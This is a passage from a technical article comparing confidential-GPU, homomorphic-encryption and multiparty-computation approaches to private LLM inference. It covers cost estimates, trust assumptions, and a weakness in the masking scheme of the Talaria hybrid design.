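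Das and colleagues compared the published conditions of 62 systems, which form 1,891 pairs. Only 395 pairs used compatible kinds of model. Requiring the same treatment of the model's accuracy left 277, and requiring the same threat model, privacy goals and accounting of costs left 58. After the remaining checks on batching, network and reporting, only one pair was directly comparable.

That pair is NEXUS and Euston, a 2026 homomorphic encryption system whose developers reimplemented NEXUS. Even these two papers differ on whether to count preparation on the user's computer in the total time. Researchers often compare BOLT and BumbleBee, which both run BERT-Base with two parties, but BOLT doesn't state whether its time is averaged over a batch. *FuseFSS* (2026), which measures a two-server GPU system, does not compare its results directly with either system's because they use different hardware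 and protocols.

Only one pair counts as a match under strict rules. Treating every missing detail as a match raises the count to 93 pairs, still only 5% of the total. Das and colleagues also found that no paper's main speedup came from better cryptography alone, because changes in the model, hardware or accounting always contributed. The figures therefore don't establish which cryptographic system is best, but these differences are too small to explain the gap between all of them and a confidential GPU.

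### The cost of one answer

A comparison on the same type of GPU shows the size of the gap. It uses these assumptions:

- Each server has one H100, which costs $3 an hour, and handles one user at a time. The price is only an example and doesn't affect the ratios.
- The model is Llama 8B, the prompt has 128 tokens and the answer has 100.
- The confidential server takes 0.1 seconds to produce the first token, which is slower than the earlier H100 measurements imply, and 8.11 milliseconds for each later one.
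- The homomorphic server takes 94.5 seconds per token because it processes the text again each time. An encrypted KV cache could reduce this, while the growing text would increase it.
- The comparison leaves out network delays, encryption on the user's computer and the price of CPU memory.

| Measure | Confidential H100 | Homomorphic encryption | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to first token | 0.1 s | 94.5 s | 945 |
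| Time for 100 tokens | 0.9 s | 2.6 hours | 10,500 |
| Average time per token | 0.009 s | 94.5 s | 10,500 |
| Cost per million output tokens | $7.50 | $78,750 | 10,500 |

Confidential mode adds only about half a millisecond per token, so removing its overhead would hardly change the ratios. Running the homomorphic server on eight H100s would shorten the time to first token to 25.3 seconds but more than double that token's cost, because the work would take 202 GPU-seconds instead of 94.5.

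The cost gap grows when many users share the confidential GPU. An H100 running Mistral-7B in confidential mode reached 1,239 tokens per second. At that rate, a million tokens would cost about $0.67, less than a hundred-thousandth of the homomorphic price. The homomorphic price also omits memory, which would raise it further. Jayashankar and colleagues put the encoded weights of Llama-3-8B at 112 terabytes before compression, which their method reduces by a factor of about 100.

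### What users have to trust

A user of a confidential GPU trusts the chip makers and their signing keys, and relies on the hardware to resist attack. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (Duddu and He, 2026) states this assumption and excludes side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from signals such as timing. The security of CKKS depends instead on the difficulty of a mathematical problem called ring learning with errors. A flaw in the server's processor can't expose the prompt, because the decryption key never leaves the user.

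The methods also differ in how they protect the weights and whether they guarantee a correct answer:

| Method | What users rely on | Who can read the weights | Protection against a false result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidential GPU | Chip makers and the chip's resistance to attack | Software inside the TEE, but not the operator | Attestation and hardware isolation |
| FHE, as in Themis and Cerium | Mathematics | The server's operator | None |
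| MPC between user and provider | Mathematics, and usually both sides following the protocol | The provider | Usually none |
| MPC with several servers or a helper | The same, plus no collusion | No single server, if the owner also splits the weights | Usually none |

FHE suits a provider that runs its own model on its own servers. It doesn't help a developer who wants to hide weights from a cloud company, because the server needs them in plaintext. Confidential computing can protect both the prompts and the weights from the cloud company.

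Some MPC systems can protect integrity, although *Confidential LLM Inference* lists integrity as an advantage of TEEs and states that neither MPC nor homomorphic encryption can protect it. Of the 62 systems that Das and colleagues studied, four protect against parties that break the protocol, and 55 assume that every party follows it. Most published MPC speeds are therefore for systems with a weaker guarantee than TEEs offer when they work as designed.

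Neither hardware protection nor cryptographic inference hides everything. Fan and colleagues' system still reveals the prompt's length and the computation time to the server. Duddu and He note that a model inside a TEE can reveal one party's secrets in its answer to another party, and cryptographic inference would not prevent this either.

### Disguised matrix products

Hybrid designs keep the sensitive steps in a TEE and send the heavy arithmetic to ordinary GPUs. *Your Inference Request Will Become a Black Box* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents one such design, Talaria. A confidential VM controlled by the user handles softmax, normalization, token selection and the KV cache, while the provider's GPU holds the weights and does the matrix multiplications.

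The VM hides its data *E* by adding a random mask *M*. The GPU multiplies the sum by the weights *W*:

(*E* + *M*)*W* = *EW* + *MW*

The VM then subtracts *MW* to get the true result. It can't compute *MW* directly because it doesn't have the weights, so during setup it sends the GPU public mask rows and gets back their products with *W*. For each token, it mixes the rows in new secret proportions to form *M* and mixes the stored products in the same proportions to get *MW*.

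In tests on H800 GPUs, the best attack recovered about 97.6% of prompt tokens without protection and 1.3% with Talaria. Talaria's answers were identical to the unprotected model's. Talaria was also faster than two other protected designs in tests with 1 to 32 users. However, one of those designs loaded a separate copy of the model for each user, and the confidential servers in earlier sections let many users share one copy.

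Talaria's frequent exchanges could make it slower than an ordinary confidential GPU. A model with 36 layers and four exchanges per layer needs 144 exchanges per token. If each exchange added 50 microseconds, the total delay would be 7.2 milliseconds per token, almost as long as the confidential H100 above takes for a whole token.

The masks also appear weaker than the paper's security proof requires. Each token's data contains more numbers than there are public rows, so every mask follows a known pattern. Suppose the data consists of two numbers and the only public row is (1, 1). Every mask then adds the same amount to both numbers, and the GPU can subtract one masked number from the other to learn their exact difference. Huang and colleagues warn in their appendix against masks that follow a known pattern like this. They didn't include this subtraction in the attacks they tested, so the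 1.3% doesn't show that the data is safe from it. Adding enough independent rows to remove the pattern would let the VM calculate the weights from the stored products, so this design can't fully protect both the data and the weights.

*Towards Confidential and Efficient LLM Inference with Dual Privacy Protection* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) avoids the repeated exchanges by changing the prompt. An SGX enclave on the user's machine replaces rare words, which the system treats as sensitive, with randomly chosen words of similar meaning. It then runs the model's first layer and sends the result to ordinary A100s. Inference took 28.8% longer for Llama 2 7B and 38.1% longer for Llama 3 8B than with the same division of work and no protection.

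The replacements also change the model's input, and in one test BERT's accuracy at judging whether film reviews were positive fell from 90.5% to 83–84%. By default, the enclave has only a 30% chance of considering each common word for replacement, so the server still receives most common words unchanged.
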